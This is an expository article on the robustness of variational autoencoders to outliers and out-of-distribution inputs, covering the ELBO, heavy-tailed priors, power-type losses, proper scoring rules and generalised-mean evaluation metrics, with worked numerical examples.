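# Robustness of variational autoencoders to outlying and out-of-distribution inputs

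## What is a variational autoencoder, and how can unusual inputs upset it?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learns a probability distribution over data, such as images of handwritten digits. Kingma and Welling introduced the design in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). The encoder compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder turns a code back into an input. After training, a VAE can generate new examples that resemble the training data and estimate how probable a particular input is. Engineers therefore use VAEs to look for anomalies. *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) describes VAEs as especially prominent among methods that flag observations the model reconstructs badly.

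The usual theory assumes that every example is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Real data often violate this assumption. Mislabelled items and other outliers sometimes make up as much as a tenth of a large dataset, according to *Robust Variational Autoencoder* (Akrami, Joshi and colleagues, 2019). A deployed model will also receive inputs that its training set barely covered or did not contain. Researchers have responded with altered training losses, distributions that give extreme values more probability, and separate scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They call nearly all of these methods "robust", but the word covers several aims, and a method that helps with one can harm another.

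### Encoder, decoder and the evidence lower bound

The code is a list of numbers, the latent variable z. A scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, while z may have between 2 and 20. The model assumes each image is generated in two steps. First, z is drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z). In most VAEs this is a standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then the decoder converts z into a distribution over images, p(x|z). For black-and-white images, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is on.

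The encoder works in the opposite direction, from images to codes. Given an image x, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate. These define a Gaussian q(z|x) over the codes that could have produced x, so each image corresponds to a small cloud of codes rather than a single point.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the whole model gives to each training image, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. With a neural network as decoder this integral has no closed form, and estimating it with random draws from the prior fails in practice, since almost all draws decode into some other image. Kingma and Welling's solution was to maximise a quantity that is easy to estimate and can never exceed ln p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

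ELBO(x) = E[ln p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here E is the average over codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution for x. The first term is the expected reconstruction log-likelihood, which rises as the decoder gets better at reproducing x from these codes. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it reduces to the scaled negative squared error between x and its reconstruction. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of ln q(z|x) − ln p(z), which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), this term stops the encoder from collapsing each image to a single point, which would turn the VAE into an ordinary autoencoder, and keeps the codes in the region that the prior covers.

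For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior the KL term has an exact formula, a sum over the latent coordinates j:

KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ² )

The penalty on a coordinate is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. It grows with the square of μ, so codes far from the origin are heavily penalised, and it grows without limit as σ shrinks towards zero. Estimating the reconstruction term requires sampling a code z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Writing z this way lets the training algorithm adjust μ and σ by gradient steps. Kingma and Welling found that one sample per image was enough when they trained on batches of about 100.

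In a toy example, an image has three pixels and z has one coordinate. The decoder outputs the pixel probabilities (0.9, 0.2, 0.8) when z is positive and (0.1, 0.8, 0.2) otherwise. A real decoder varies smoothly, but this one switches abruptly to keep the arithmetic short. For the input x = (1, 0, 1), the encoder returns μ = 1 and σ = 0.5.

- The KL term is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = 0.818. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.
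- For a positive code the decoder gives x the probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. For any other code it gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004.
- The encoder's Gaussian has 97.7% of its mass on positive codes, so the expected reconstruction log-likelihood is 0.977 × ln 0.576 + 0.023 × ln 0.004 = −0.665.
- The ELBO is −0.665 − 0.818 = −1.483.

In this toy example, the integral is also easy to compute. The prior has half its mass on each side of zero, so p(x) = ½ × 0.576 + ½ × 0.004 = 0.290, and ln p(x) = −1.238. The ELBO is 0.245 lower. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that this gap always equals the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the true distribution of z given x. Here the true distribution looks like half a bell curve, with 99.3% of its mass on positive codes, and no Gaussian can match that shape exactly.

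### Reconstruction likelihood is not marginal likelihood

In the toy example, the probability of x can be measured in two ways. The reconstruction likelihood is the probability the decoder assigns to x when z is drawn from the encoder's distribution for that x, and it is 0.576 for nearly every draw. The marginal likelihood is the probability the whole model assigns to x. It is the decoder's probability for x averaged over codes drawn from the prior, which is 0.290.

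A factor of two between the reconstruction likelihood and the marginal likelihood is harmless, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose another model's decoder produces an odd image with probability 0.9 when z exceeds 3 and practically never otherwise. If the encoder maps this image to μ = 4 with a small σ, the reconstruction likelihood is about 0.9. But a standard Gaussian exceeds 3 only about once in 740 draws, so the marginal likelihood is about 0.0012. The discrepancy shows up in the KL term, where the mean alone contributes 4²/2 = 8 nats. A VAE can therefore reconstruct an input very well even when that input is very improbable under the model as a whole.

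Published results do not always distinguish reconstruction likelihood from marginal likelihood. *Coupled VAE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a reconstruction likelihood, which measures how well the model reproduces a digit from that digit's own code, but several of the paper's captions call it "marginal likelihood". The reported values do not measure how often the model would generate such a digit.

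Marginal likelihoods are also difficult to use because a VAE can only estimate them. The standard method draws several codes from the encoder, weights each by p(x, z)/q(z|x), and averages the weights. The average approaches the true value as the number of draws grows, and with a single draw its logarithm is the ELBO estimate. Partly for such practical reasons, many detectors use reconstruction error instead. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) prefers it for radar because it takes little computation and makes the false-alarm rate easy to control, whereas likelihoods are hard to calibrate in very high dimensions. But an expressive autoencoder sometimes reconstructs out-of-distribution inputs with low error, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

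### Three ways for an input to be unusual

Akrami and colleagues trained VAEs with two latent coordinates on images from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, mixed with pure noise images that made up a tenth of the training set. The ordinary VAE learned to encode and reproduce the noise along with the digits, and the noise strongly disturbed the arrangement of the digits in the latent space. A method is robust, in the traditional statistical sense, if contaminating the sample barely changes the fit, so a robust VAE would end up nearly the same as one trained on the clean digits alone. Maximum likelihood is not robust because it treats every training example as a true sample, and because the logarithm of a small probability has no lower limit, so a few badly fitting images can dominate the loss. The ordinary VAE is over-confident here in that it gives substantial probability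 to noise, as if the noise images were digits.

A blurred 4 poses another problem. The training set is clean and the image really is a 4, but a smeared lens or a shaky hand blurs it when the model is in use. Cao and colleagues tested digits altered by shear, a glass-like blur and three kinds of noise. Rare but undamaged inputs pose the same problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images, so a car's sign detector may fail to learn it. A good model would still give a blurred or rare input a reasonable probability and reconstruct something recognisable. Here, "robust" means that the model avoids giving disastrously low probabilities to things that do happen. An "over-confident" model does give them such probabilities, like a forecaster who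 puts the odds of a flood at one in a billion in a town that floods every century.

The last situation concerns images of a kind the VAE was not trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The VAE assigned the house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs. A good model would do the reverse, or at least support some score that marks the house numbers as out of distribution, so that the system using it can decline to act on them. In this sense, a VAE is "robust" if it helps to identify out-of-distribution inputs and "over-confident" if it gives them too much probability or certainty.

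The terminology is also confusing, since Hodge and colleagues, following an earlier survey, use "out-of-distribution detection" to cover outliers, novelties and anomalies as well. Resistance to inputs that an adversary has perturbed to fool a network is another kind of robustness, with its own literature.

Studies of detection usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random unusual input above a random normal one. If three normal images score 1, 2 and 4 and two unusual ones score 3 and 5, the unusual image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score normal inputs above unusual ones. The AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, so it does not show how many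 false alarms a detector would raise in use. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) used the estimated likelihood of a VAE as a detector, with low likelihood as the sign of a foreign input. The model had learned images of clothing, and the foreign images were handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.165, which means that the digit had a higher estimated likelihood than the clothing in about five pairs out of six.

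### Heavy tails, and why the aims conflict

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. The density of a standard Gaussian falls as exp(−z²/2), which is extremely fast. Student's t distribution falls much more slowly. In one dimension, with centre 0 and scale 1, its density is proportional to

(1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

where ν, the degrees of freedom, sets the weight of the tail. Far from the centre this behaves like a power of z, and statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. As ν grows the curve approaches the Gaussian. The coupling κ that appears in some of the VAE literature is 1/ν, so κ = 0 is the Gaussian case. With ν = 3, a draw exceeds 3 about once in 35 times, against once in 740 for the Gaussian. Beyond 6 the contrast is about one in 216 against one in a billion.

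Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) argue in *t^3-Variational Autoencoder* that the Gaussian prior is too tight for real data. They cite evidence that ordinary VAEs already place many codes where the prior has little density, and they propose t distributions so that the codes can spread out.

In the second toy example, the odd image had a marginal likelihood of about 0.0012, because only codes above 3 produce it. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a t distribution with ν = 3, and keeping the same decoder, raises this likelihood to 0.026, about 21 times as much. The increase is the same whether the image is a genuine but unusual 7, in which case the model has improved, or a letter from another dataset, in which case the model has become worse at detecting it.

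A model can avoid this conflict if it has learned what eccentric sevens look like, because it can then raise their probability without raising that of letters. The trade-off arises when the model treats the two alike, and ordinary training does little to separate them. Training minimises a KL divergence in the direction that heavily penalises low probability on the training data but, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* points out, only slightly penalises probability placed where there are no data. In *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) found a related tension among β-VAEs, which put an adjustable weight on the KL term. Models with a more constrained latent space detected anomalies better but reconstructed images less well. A sparse variant avoided some of this loss, improving detection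 while keeping reconstruction quality high.

Ignoring outliers in the training set can also conflict with accommodating rare inputs. Akrami and colleagues changed the loss so that improbable training images count for less, while the coupled loss of Cao and colleagues makes them count for more. If one training image in a hundred is strange, the right method depends on whether the strange images are noise or rare digits, and the images aren't labeled as either. When Akrami and colleagues set their correction too strong, the model rejected some of the normal images along with the outliers.

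Heavy-tailed distributions reduce this conflict. In a t model, an observation at distance Δ from the centre is weighted in proportion to (ν + d)/(ν + Δ²) when the centre is estimated, where d is the number of dimensions. With ν = 3 and d = 1, the weight is 1 at a distance of 1 and about 0.10 at a distance of 6. *Pro-t-VAE* (2026) derives weights of this kind for clusters of latent codes and concludes that far outliers have a negligible effect on the centre of a cluster. The t distribution still assigns these outliers some probability, which is why *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) can describe it as both capturing outliers and downweighting them. This makes detectors that rely on low marginal likelihood less effective, because out-of-distribution inputs can also be assigned that probability if their codes fall in the same region as those of rare inputs.

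## How does a training loss decide how much an outlier counts?

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss on a batch of examples would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, which is an average over the examples. An outlier affects training only through its share of this average, which depends on the formula that converts an example's probability into a loss. The losses that Akrami and colleagues and Cao and colleagues chose have opposite effects because the sign of one exponent differs between them.

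### Three losses and their weights

Let p be the probability that a model gives to something that actually occurred, such as a training image or the correct label of a photograph. Ordinary training uses the log loss. Two alternatives replace the logarithm with a power of p, where s is a small positive number:

- log loss: −ln p
- power loss: (1 − p^s)/s
- inverse-power loss: (p^−s − 1)/s

All three are zero when p = 1, and the two power forms turn into the log loss as s goes to zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of p^s is s·p^s times the gradient of ln p. The gradient of the power loss is therefore −p^s ∇ln p, that of the inverse-power loss is −p^−s ∇ln p, and that of the log loss is simply −∇ln p. For a given example, all three losses push the parameters in the same direction, the one that makes the example more probable. They differ only in the weight on that push, which is 1, p^s or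 p^−s. For s = 0.18 the weights are:

| Probability p | Log loss | Power loss | Inverse-power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.08 | 12.0 |

The choice of loss hardly matters for well-modelled examples. But an example with p = 0.000001 counts about a twelfth as much under the power loss as under the log loss, and twelve times as much under the inverse-power loss. The power loss also never exceeds 1/s, which is 5.6 here, however improbable the example. At that probability, the log loss is 13.8 and the inverse-power loss is 61.

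The log loss gives every example a weight of 1 but still emphasises improbable ones, because ∇ln p = ∇p/p, as Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. They used the power loss to train image classifiers on partly mislabelled data. At s = 1 the loss is 1 − p and the extra emphasis disappears, which helps against wrong labels but makes learning very slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network trained with a multiple of this loss never exceeded 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data. With the log loss, the network reached 39.92% after seven passes. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore recommend values of s between 0 and 1.

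A VAE assigns probabilities to whole images, and these are far below one in a million. If a decoder gives each of the 784 pixels of a digit the probability 0.9, the whole image has probability 0.9^784, or about 10^−36. Training depends on the relative weight of two images, which depends on the difference between their log-likelihoods. A value of s that has a mild effect for labels can have a drastic one for images. With s = 0.18, for example, an image whose log-likelihood is 20 nats below another's gets 1/37 of the other's weight under the power loss and 37 times the other's weight under the inverse-power loss.

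### Two losses, both called robust

Researchers call both the power loss and the inverse-power loss robust, although the power loss largely ignores outliers and the inverse-power loss concentrates training on them. In *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017) use "robust" in its traditional statistical sense. Their method multiplies each example's gradient by a positive power of that example's probability, so outliers have little effect.

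Nelson, Scannell and Landau (2011), in *A Risk Profile for Information Fusion Algorithms*, use the word for the inverse-power loss and call the power loss "decisive". They were scoring algorithms that combine evidence from several sources into a probability. An algorithm that gives a tiny probability to something that then happens pays dearly under the inverse-power loss, so the algorithms that score well are those that avoid extreme probabilities. The paper also cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the view that robustness means discarding information to become less sensitive to outliers. The two ideas are compatible if one separates the score from the algorithm: a score that is very sensitive to surprises favours algorithms that commit themselves less. Used as a training loss, however, the same score makes the fitted parameters more sensitive to each strange example. (The coupling in the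 2011 paper has the opposite sign from the κ of later work, so there the inverse-power loss has negative κ.)

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) derives the same two losses in a different way. It starts with any loss f and minimises (1/t) ln(average of e^(tf)), where t is an adjustable "tilt". If f is the log loss, −ln p, then e^(tf) equals p^−t. Since the logarithm does not change where the minimum lies, a tilt of t = s gives the same fitted model as the inverse-power loss, and t = −s gives the same model as the power loss. According to the paper, positive tilts magnify outliers, which is useful when a model should perform acceptably for every subgroup, and negative tilts suppress them, which is useful when the data are noisy. The paper also proves, for a class of simple regression models, that raising a positive tilt never increases the largest loss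 and never decreases the average loss.

Li and colleagues tested negative tilts on a dataset on the biological activity of chemical compounds, replacing some of the training targets with random numbers. With 80% of the targets corrupted, ordinary least squares had a root-mean-square error of 4.74 on clean test data. A tilt of −2 reduced it to 1.68, and a model trained only on the uncorrupted samples achieved 1.04. They note that the outliers were unstructured noise, which is why a method could find the pattern in the clean minority. Corrupted data that formed a pattern of their own would be harder to ignore.

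### The best report under each loss

The losses also differ when the data are perfectly clean. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities π₁, …, πₙ of n possible outcomes and may report any probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that sum to 1. If outcome i occurs, the forecaster receives the score pᵢ^r/r. Up to a constant, r = s gives the power loss with its sign reversed, and r = −s does the same for the inverse-power loss. The forecaster wants to maximise the expected score

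Σᵢ πᵢ pᵢ^r / r, subject to Σᵢ pᵢ = 1.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must bring no gain, so the derivative πᵢ pᵢ^(r−1) must have the same value for every i. Solving for pᵢ gives, for any r below 1,

pᵢ ∝ πᵢ^(1/(1−r)).

The best report is the true distribution raised to a power and renormalised, which physicists call an escort distribution. The exponent is 1, and the best report is the true distribution itself, only in the limit r → 0, where the loss becomes the log loss.

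The power loss makes reported probabilities more extreme than the true ones, and the inverse-power loss makes them less extreme. With s = 0.18, the exponent is 1/0.82 = 1.22 for the power loss and 1/1.18 = 0.85 for the inverse-power loss. If the true probability of rain is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. The power loss raises them to 14.6 to 1, a reported probability of about 0.94, and the inverse-power loss lowers them to 6.4 to 1, a reported probability of about 0.87. An event with a true probability of 1% is reported as 0.4% under the power loss and 2% under the inverse-power loss.

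The same rule applies to continuous distributions. When the true distribution is Gaussian, the best report under the power loss is a Gaussian with the same mean and 0.82 times the variance, while under the inverse-power loss the factor is 1.18. Ferrari and Yang (2010) observed in *Maximum Lq-likelihood estimation* that for symmetric distributions this kind of distortion changes the spread but not the mean. A model trained with the uncorrected power loss therefore tends to give rare events too little probability, even though it resists contamination, while one trained with the inverse-power loss gives them too much, whether or not its training data contained any.

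These results apply to a model that can represent any distribution and has unlimited data. With limited data, a biased loss may still be better. Ferrari and Yang found that a slight distortion could substantially reduce the mean squared error of an estimate in small and moderate samples, because the reduction in random error outweighed the bias. Whether a positive or a negative exponent helped depended on the distribution and the quantity being estimated, and for some quantities neither helped.

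The bias is often harmless for classifiers. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, study the same family as α-loss, with α = 1/(1−r), and prove that the escort distribution is its unique optimum. Raising probabilities to a positive power does not change their order, so the most probable label stays the same. In a simulation, they trained linear classifiers on two overlapping clouds of points. When one class had only 2 of the 100 training points, an α of 0.65, which corresponds to an inverse-power loss, brought the boundary closer to the ideal one for balanced classes than the log loss did. When they flipped a fifth of the labels in one class, an α of 4, which corresponds to a power loss, did better. But the same two exponents would distort a VAE's estimate of how probable an image is, which is often what its users want to know.

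### How a normalising term removes the bias

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives a forecaster the best possible average score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where it was used to encourage honest forecasts. The log loss is strictly proper, but the power and inverse-power losses as written above are not proper.

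A term that depends on the entire report can repair them. The corrected power loss, when outcome x occurs, is

(1 − p(x)^s)/s + Σ_y p(y)^(1+s)/(1+s),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y, including those that did not occur. For continuous data an integral replaces the sum. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to pᵢ is now −πᵢ pᵢ^(s−1) + pᵢ^s, which is zero exactly when pᵢ = πᵢ. Putting −s in place of s corrects the inverse-power loss in the same way, for s below 1.

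In the rain example, the expected value of the uncorrected power loss is 0.282 for the honest report of 0.9 and 0.276 for the exaggerated report of 0.94, so exaggerating lowers the expected loss. The added term is larger for reports that concentrate their probability on few outcomes. It is 0.804 for the honest report and 0.817 for the exaggerated one. This brings the totals to 1.087 and 1.093, so the honest report again minimizes the expected loss.

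According to *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014), when there are more than two outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A rule that uses any other function of that probability needs an extra term to be proper. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) states that all proper rules consisting of a function of p(x) and a term that depends on the whole reported distribution belong to one family, the Bregman scores. Choosing the function of p(x) therefore fixes the extra term, apart from a constant.

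The correction gives far outliers no extra influence. In Futami and colleagues' equation for the fitted parameters, each observation still contributes p^s ∇ln p, and the correction subtracts the average of this quantity under the model, which is the same for every observation. Qin and Priebe (2013), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing via Lq-Likelihood*, describe the alternative of letting s shrink towards zero as the sample grows. This also eventually removes the bias, but the estimate gradually loses its robustness. They prefer the correction term, and they show that minimising the corrected loss amounts to minimising the density power divergence, also known as the β-divergence, on which Akrami and colleagues built their robust VAE.

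For a VAE, the sum over all outcomes can have too many terms to list. For example, there are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 784 pixels. But most decoders treat the pixels as independent once the code z is fixed, so the sum splits into a product with one simple factor per pixel.

### Generalised entropies and robust statistics

The same formulas emerged separately in information theory, physics and statistics. Claude Shannon's entropy, −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, is the expected log loss of a forecaster who reports the truth. Dawid and Musio show that every proper score defines an entropy in this way, as the lowest expected loss that anyone can achieve. For the corrected power loss the result, apart from scale and a constant, is

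(1 − Σ πᵢ^q)/(q − 1), with q = 1 + s.

Havrda and Charvát proposed entropies of this type in 1967, a few years after Alfréd Rényi generalised Shannon's entropy in a different way. Constantino Tsallis introduced the formula into statistical mechanics in 1988 to describe systems with long-range interactions or long memory, and it is now usually called Tsallis entropy. Unlike Shannon's and Rényi's entropies, it is not additive for independent events. With q = 2, one fair coin toss has an entropy of 1/2, but two independent tosses together have an entropy of 3/4 rather than 1.

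Physicists still disagree about how to normalise this entropy. Nelson (2025), in *Coupled Entropy*, notes that the constraints used with the Tsallis entropy involve a normalised escort distribution, while the entropy itself contains the same powers unnormalised. Normalising them made the function unstable, so Nelson proposes dividing the normalised version by 1 + dκ, where d is the number of dimensions and κ is the coupling. This disagreement is about the definition of the entropy and is separate from the term that makes a score proper.

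Statisticians arrived at the corrected power loss while working on the problem of bad data. Basu and colleagues published the density power divergence in 1998, and Dawid and Musio point out that the score behind it is the Tsallis score with minor changes of notation. The standard tool in this field is the influence function, which measures how far a tiny amount of contamination at a given point moves an estimate. When estimating the centre of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 under the log loss, an observation at distance d pulls the estimate in proportion to d, without limit. Under the power loss, the pull is proportional to d·exp(−sd²/2). With s = 0.18, it peaks at a distance of about 2.4 and then falls towards zero. At a distance of 6, the pull is 0.24, compared with 6 for the log loss and 153 for the inverse-power loss.

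Ghosh and Jana (2026) extend such guarantees to neural networks in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*. They prove that, for suitable settings, an outlier has bounded influence on their networks. They also prove a breakdown point of 50%, which means that, for most contaminating distributions of practical interest, nearly half the data would have to be corrupt before the estimates could become arbitrarily bad. For ordinary maximum-likelihood training, the breakdown point of the predictions is zero. The theorems cover networks that predict a single number from given inputs, so they do not automatically apply to a VAE.

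### The current use of Tsallis losses in AI

By 2026 the Tsallis index q was used well beyond loss functions. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* describes its use in attention mechanisms that ignore most of their inputs, in reinforcement learning and in search algorithms, where q = 1 gives the standard method and other values give alternatives. The survey also notes that authors use incompatible conventions. For the entropy, it associates robustness to outliers with q above 1. For the loss −ln_q p, where ln_q p = (p^(1−q) − 1)/(1 − q), values below 1 give robustness, and values above 1 penalize improbable data more heavily than the log loss does. The same method can fit both descriptions. For example, the corrected power loss with s = 0.18 has an entropy index of 1.18 and a logarithm index of 0.82.

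The survey includes a small experiment in which a network learned to sort partly mislabelled points into three classes. The value of q was chosen on a separate set of clean examples, because tuning it on the noisy training data would have favoured whatever value best fitted the wrong labels. With 20% of the labels corrupted, accuracy on clean test data rose from 68.5% with the log loss to 76.6% with the chosen q, and with 40% corrupted it rose from 53.2% to 64.8%. The chosen values of q were 0.17 and 0.08, equivalent to s = 0.83 and 0.92, which suppress outliers much more strongly than the values in the examples above. With clean labels, the choice of q made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

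The experiment measured only classification accuracy, so it could not detect the sharpened probabilities that an uncorrected power loss produces. At s = 0.83, the loss is lowest when the network raises the true probabilities to a power of about 6 and rescales them to sum to 1. With two classes, a true probability of 0.6 would become 0.92. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* lists as an open problem how the index relates to formal guarantees of robustness or calibration (the agreement of reported probabilities with actual frequencies).

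## How are robustness, accuracy and decisiveness measured and compared?

A trained VAE gives each test image a likelihood, so a test on 5,000 images produces 5,000 numbers. The papers on the coupled VAE condense these into three averages, called Decisiveness, Accuracy and Robustness. All three are generalised means. For likelihoods p₁, …, p_N and a power r, the generalised mean is

M_r = ( (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ^r )^(1/r).

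As r goes to zero this becomes the geometric mean, the N-th root of the product of all the likelihoods.

| Metric | r | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | 1 | (1/N) Σ pᵢ |
| Accuracy | 0 | (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N) |
| Robustness | −2/3 | ( (1/N) Σ pᵢ^(−2/3) )^(−3/2) |

A larger r gives more weight to large likelihoods and less to small ones, so Robustness never exceeds Accuracy, which never exceeds Decisiveness. The three are equal only when every image has the same likelihood.

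Each metric is an average loss converted back into a probability. Accuracy is e raised to minus the average log loss. Its reciprocal is the perplexity, a common measure equal to the number of equally likely outcomes that would give the same average log loss. Maximising Robustness is equivalent to minimising the average inverse-power loss with s = 2/3, and maximising Decisiveness is equivalent to minimising the average power loss with s = 1.

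### From the risk profile to r = −2/3

Nelson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011 as a "risk profile", a plot of the generalised mean against r. They tried it on handwritten digits from Dutch utility maps, with 1,000 for training and another 1,000 for testing. Six classifiers, each using a different set of features, assigned probabilities to the ten possible digits, and a fusion rule combined their outputs. Multiplying the probabilities, as if the six were independent, gave a nearly perfect score at large positive r, but the score dropped sharply at about r = −0.2. A rule tuned to the log loss scored almost as well at positive r, and its score didn't drop sharply until about r = −0.5. The multiplication rule sometimes gave the wrong digit a very high probability, which hardly affected its score at positive r.

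The 2011 paper summarised the profile at r = 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and offered the outer two values only as a starting point. *Reduced Perplexity* (Nelson, 2016) changed them to 1 and −2/3. The upper value, r = 1, gives the arithmetic mean, which was a natural choice because, for a classifier, it roughly tracks the share of correct decisions. The lower value, −2/3, came from a symmetry in a family of distributions.

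In one dimension, with centre 0 and scale 1, these distributions have a density proportional to

(1 + κx²)^(−(1+κ)/(2κ)).

A positive κ gives Student's t distribution with 1/κ degrees of freedom, and κ = 0 is the Gaussian limit. With a negative κ, the density is zero beyond a finite distance from the centre. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic in x. For the other members of the family, raising the density to the power r = −2κ/(1+κ) also gives a quadratic, a multiple of 1 + κx².

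The choice of −2/3 then takes three steps:

- Setting r = 1 gives 1 + κ = −2κ, so κ = −1/3. The density is the parabola 1 − x²/3, cut off where it reaches zero.
- The transformation κ → −κ/(1+κ) pairs each distribution that has a cut-off with a heavy-tailed one. It takes −1/3 to 1/2, and applying it again takes 1/2 back to −1/3.
- For κ = 1/2, which is Student's t with two degrees of freedom, the matching power is r = −2(1/2)/(3/2) = −2/3.

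Under this transformation, the partner of the harmonic mean (r = −1) is r = 2, not the arithmetic mean. Cao and colleagues also rejected the harmonic mean as too severe a test. For example, if a classifier gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 three times and 0.01 once, the harmonic mean is 0.039 and the −2/3 mean is 0.065.

The argument justifies −2/3 only as a reasonable convention, because it assumes a one-dimensional variable. In d dimensions, the same steps give r = −2/(2+d), which is −1/2 for two dimensions and −1/11 for twenty. The coupled-VAE papers use −2/3 regardless of the size of the latent space or the image.

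### How one image can decide the result

Suppose a test set has four images, with likelihoods 10^−20, 10^−35, 10^−40 and 10^−80.

- Decisiveness is the sum divided by 4. The largest likelihood exceeds the next by a factor of 10^15, so the result is 2.5 × 10^−21.
- For Accuracy, the exponents average to −43.75, so the result is 10^−43.75, or about 1.8 × 10^−44.
- For Robustness, the likelihoods raised to the power −2/3 are about 10^13.3, 10^23.3, 10^26.7 and 10^53.3. The last one swamps the others. Dividing it by 4 and raising the result to the power −3/2 gives 4^1.5 × 10^−80 = 8 × 10^−80.

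The same reasoning works for any number of images. When r is positive and one likelihood is far larger than the rest, the sum Σ pᵢ^r is almost equal to p_max^r, so M_r ≈ p_max × N^(−1/r). When r is negative, the smallest likelihood dominates instead, and M_r ≈ p_min × N^(−1/r). This gives

Decisiveness ≈ p_max / N and Robustness ≈ p_min × N^1.5.

These expressions are also exact bounds. Decisiveness always lies between p_max/N and p_max, and Robustness between p_min and p_min × N^1.5. For 5,000 images, N^1.5 is about 350,000, so Robustness is within six orders of magnitude of the lowest image likelihood, while the likelihoods can span more than sixty orders of magnitude.

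If the experimenter removes the worst of the four images because it was a scanning error, Robustness rises from 8 × 10^−80 to 5 × 10^−40, Accuracy rises from 10^−43.75 to 10^−31.7, and Decisiveness barely changes. Removing the best image instead lowers Decisiveness by fifteen orders of magnitude. A new model that made the three better images 100,000 times more likely but the worst one 100 times less likely would have 100 times lower Robustness than the original model.

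With probabilities spread this widely, the harmonic mean is hardly more severe than Robustness. It is about p_min × N, which for 5,000 images is about 70 times lower than Robustness, a small difference compared with the spread.

Robustness also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose the log-likelihoods are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 nats. The worst of 100 images will typically lie about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 5,000 about 3.7. For the same model, Robustness would then be about 41 orders of magnitude below Accuracy in the smaller test and 58 in the larger one. With unlimited data the gap would approach 232 orders of magnitude, but no real test set is large enough to show this. Robustness values are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same images.

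A likelihood of exactly zero makes both Accuracy and Robustness zero. In *Assessing Probabilistic Inference by Comparing the Generalized Mean*, Nelson (2017) recommends choosing a precision limit and keeping every reported probability above it. The paper's examples use 0.01, which suits a classifier. For images, a limit of 10^−60 would raise the Robustness in the four-image example from 8 × 10^−80 to 8 × 10^−60, so the result would depend on the limit chosen. Using log-likelihoods throughout the calculation is safer, since single-precision arithmetic rounds 10^−80 to zero.

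### Hedging, certainty and the case for three numbers

Only Accuracy gives a forecaster a reason to report the true probabilities. Under a generalised mean with exponent r, the best report is an escort distribution, which raises each true probability to the power 1/(1−r) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For Robustness this power is 0.6. If the true probability of rain is 0.9, the odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 9^0.6, or about 3.7 to 1, and the best report is about 0.79. For Decisiveness the expected score is a weighted sum of the reported probabilities, so the forecaster does best by reporting a probability of 1 for the likelier outcome.

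Over many days, 90% of them rainy, the three reports would score as follows:

| Reported chance of rain | Decisiveness | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.732 | 0.692 | 0.647 |
| 0.90 (the truth) | 0.820 | 0.722 | 0.585 |
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

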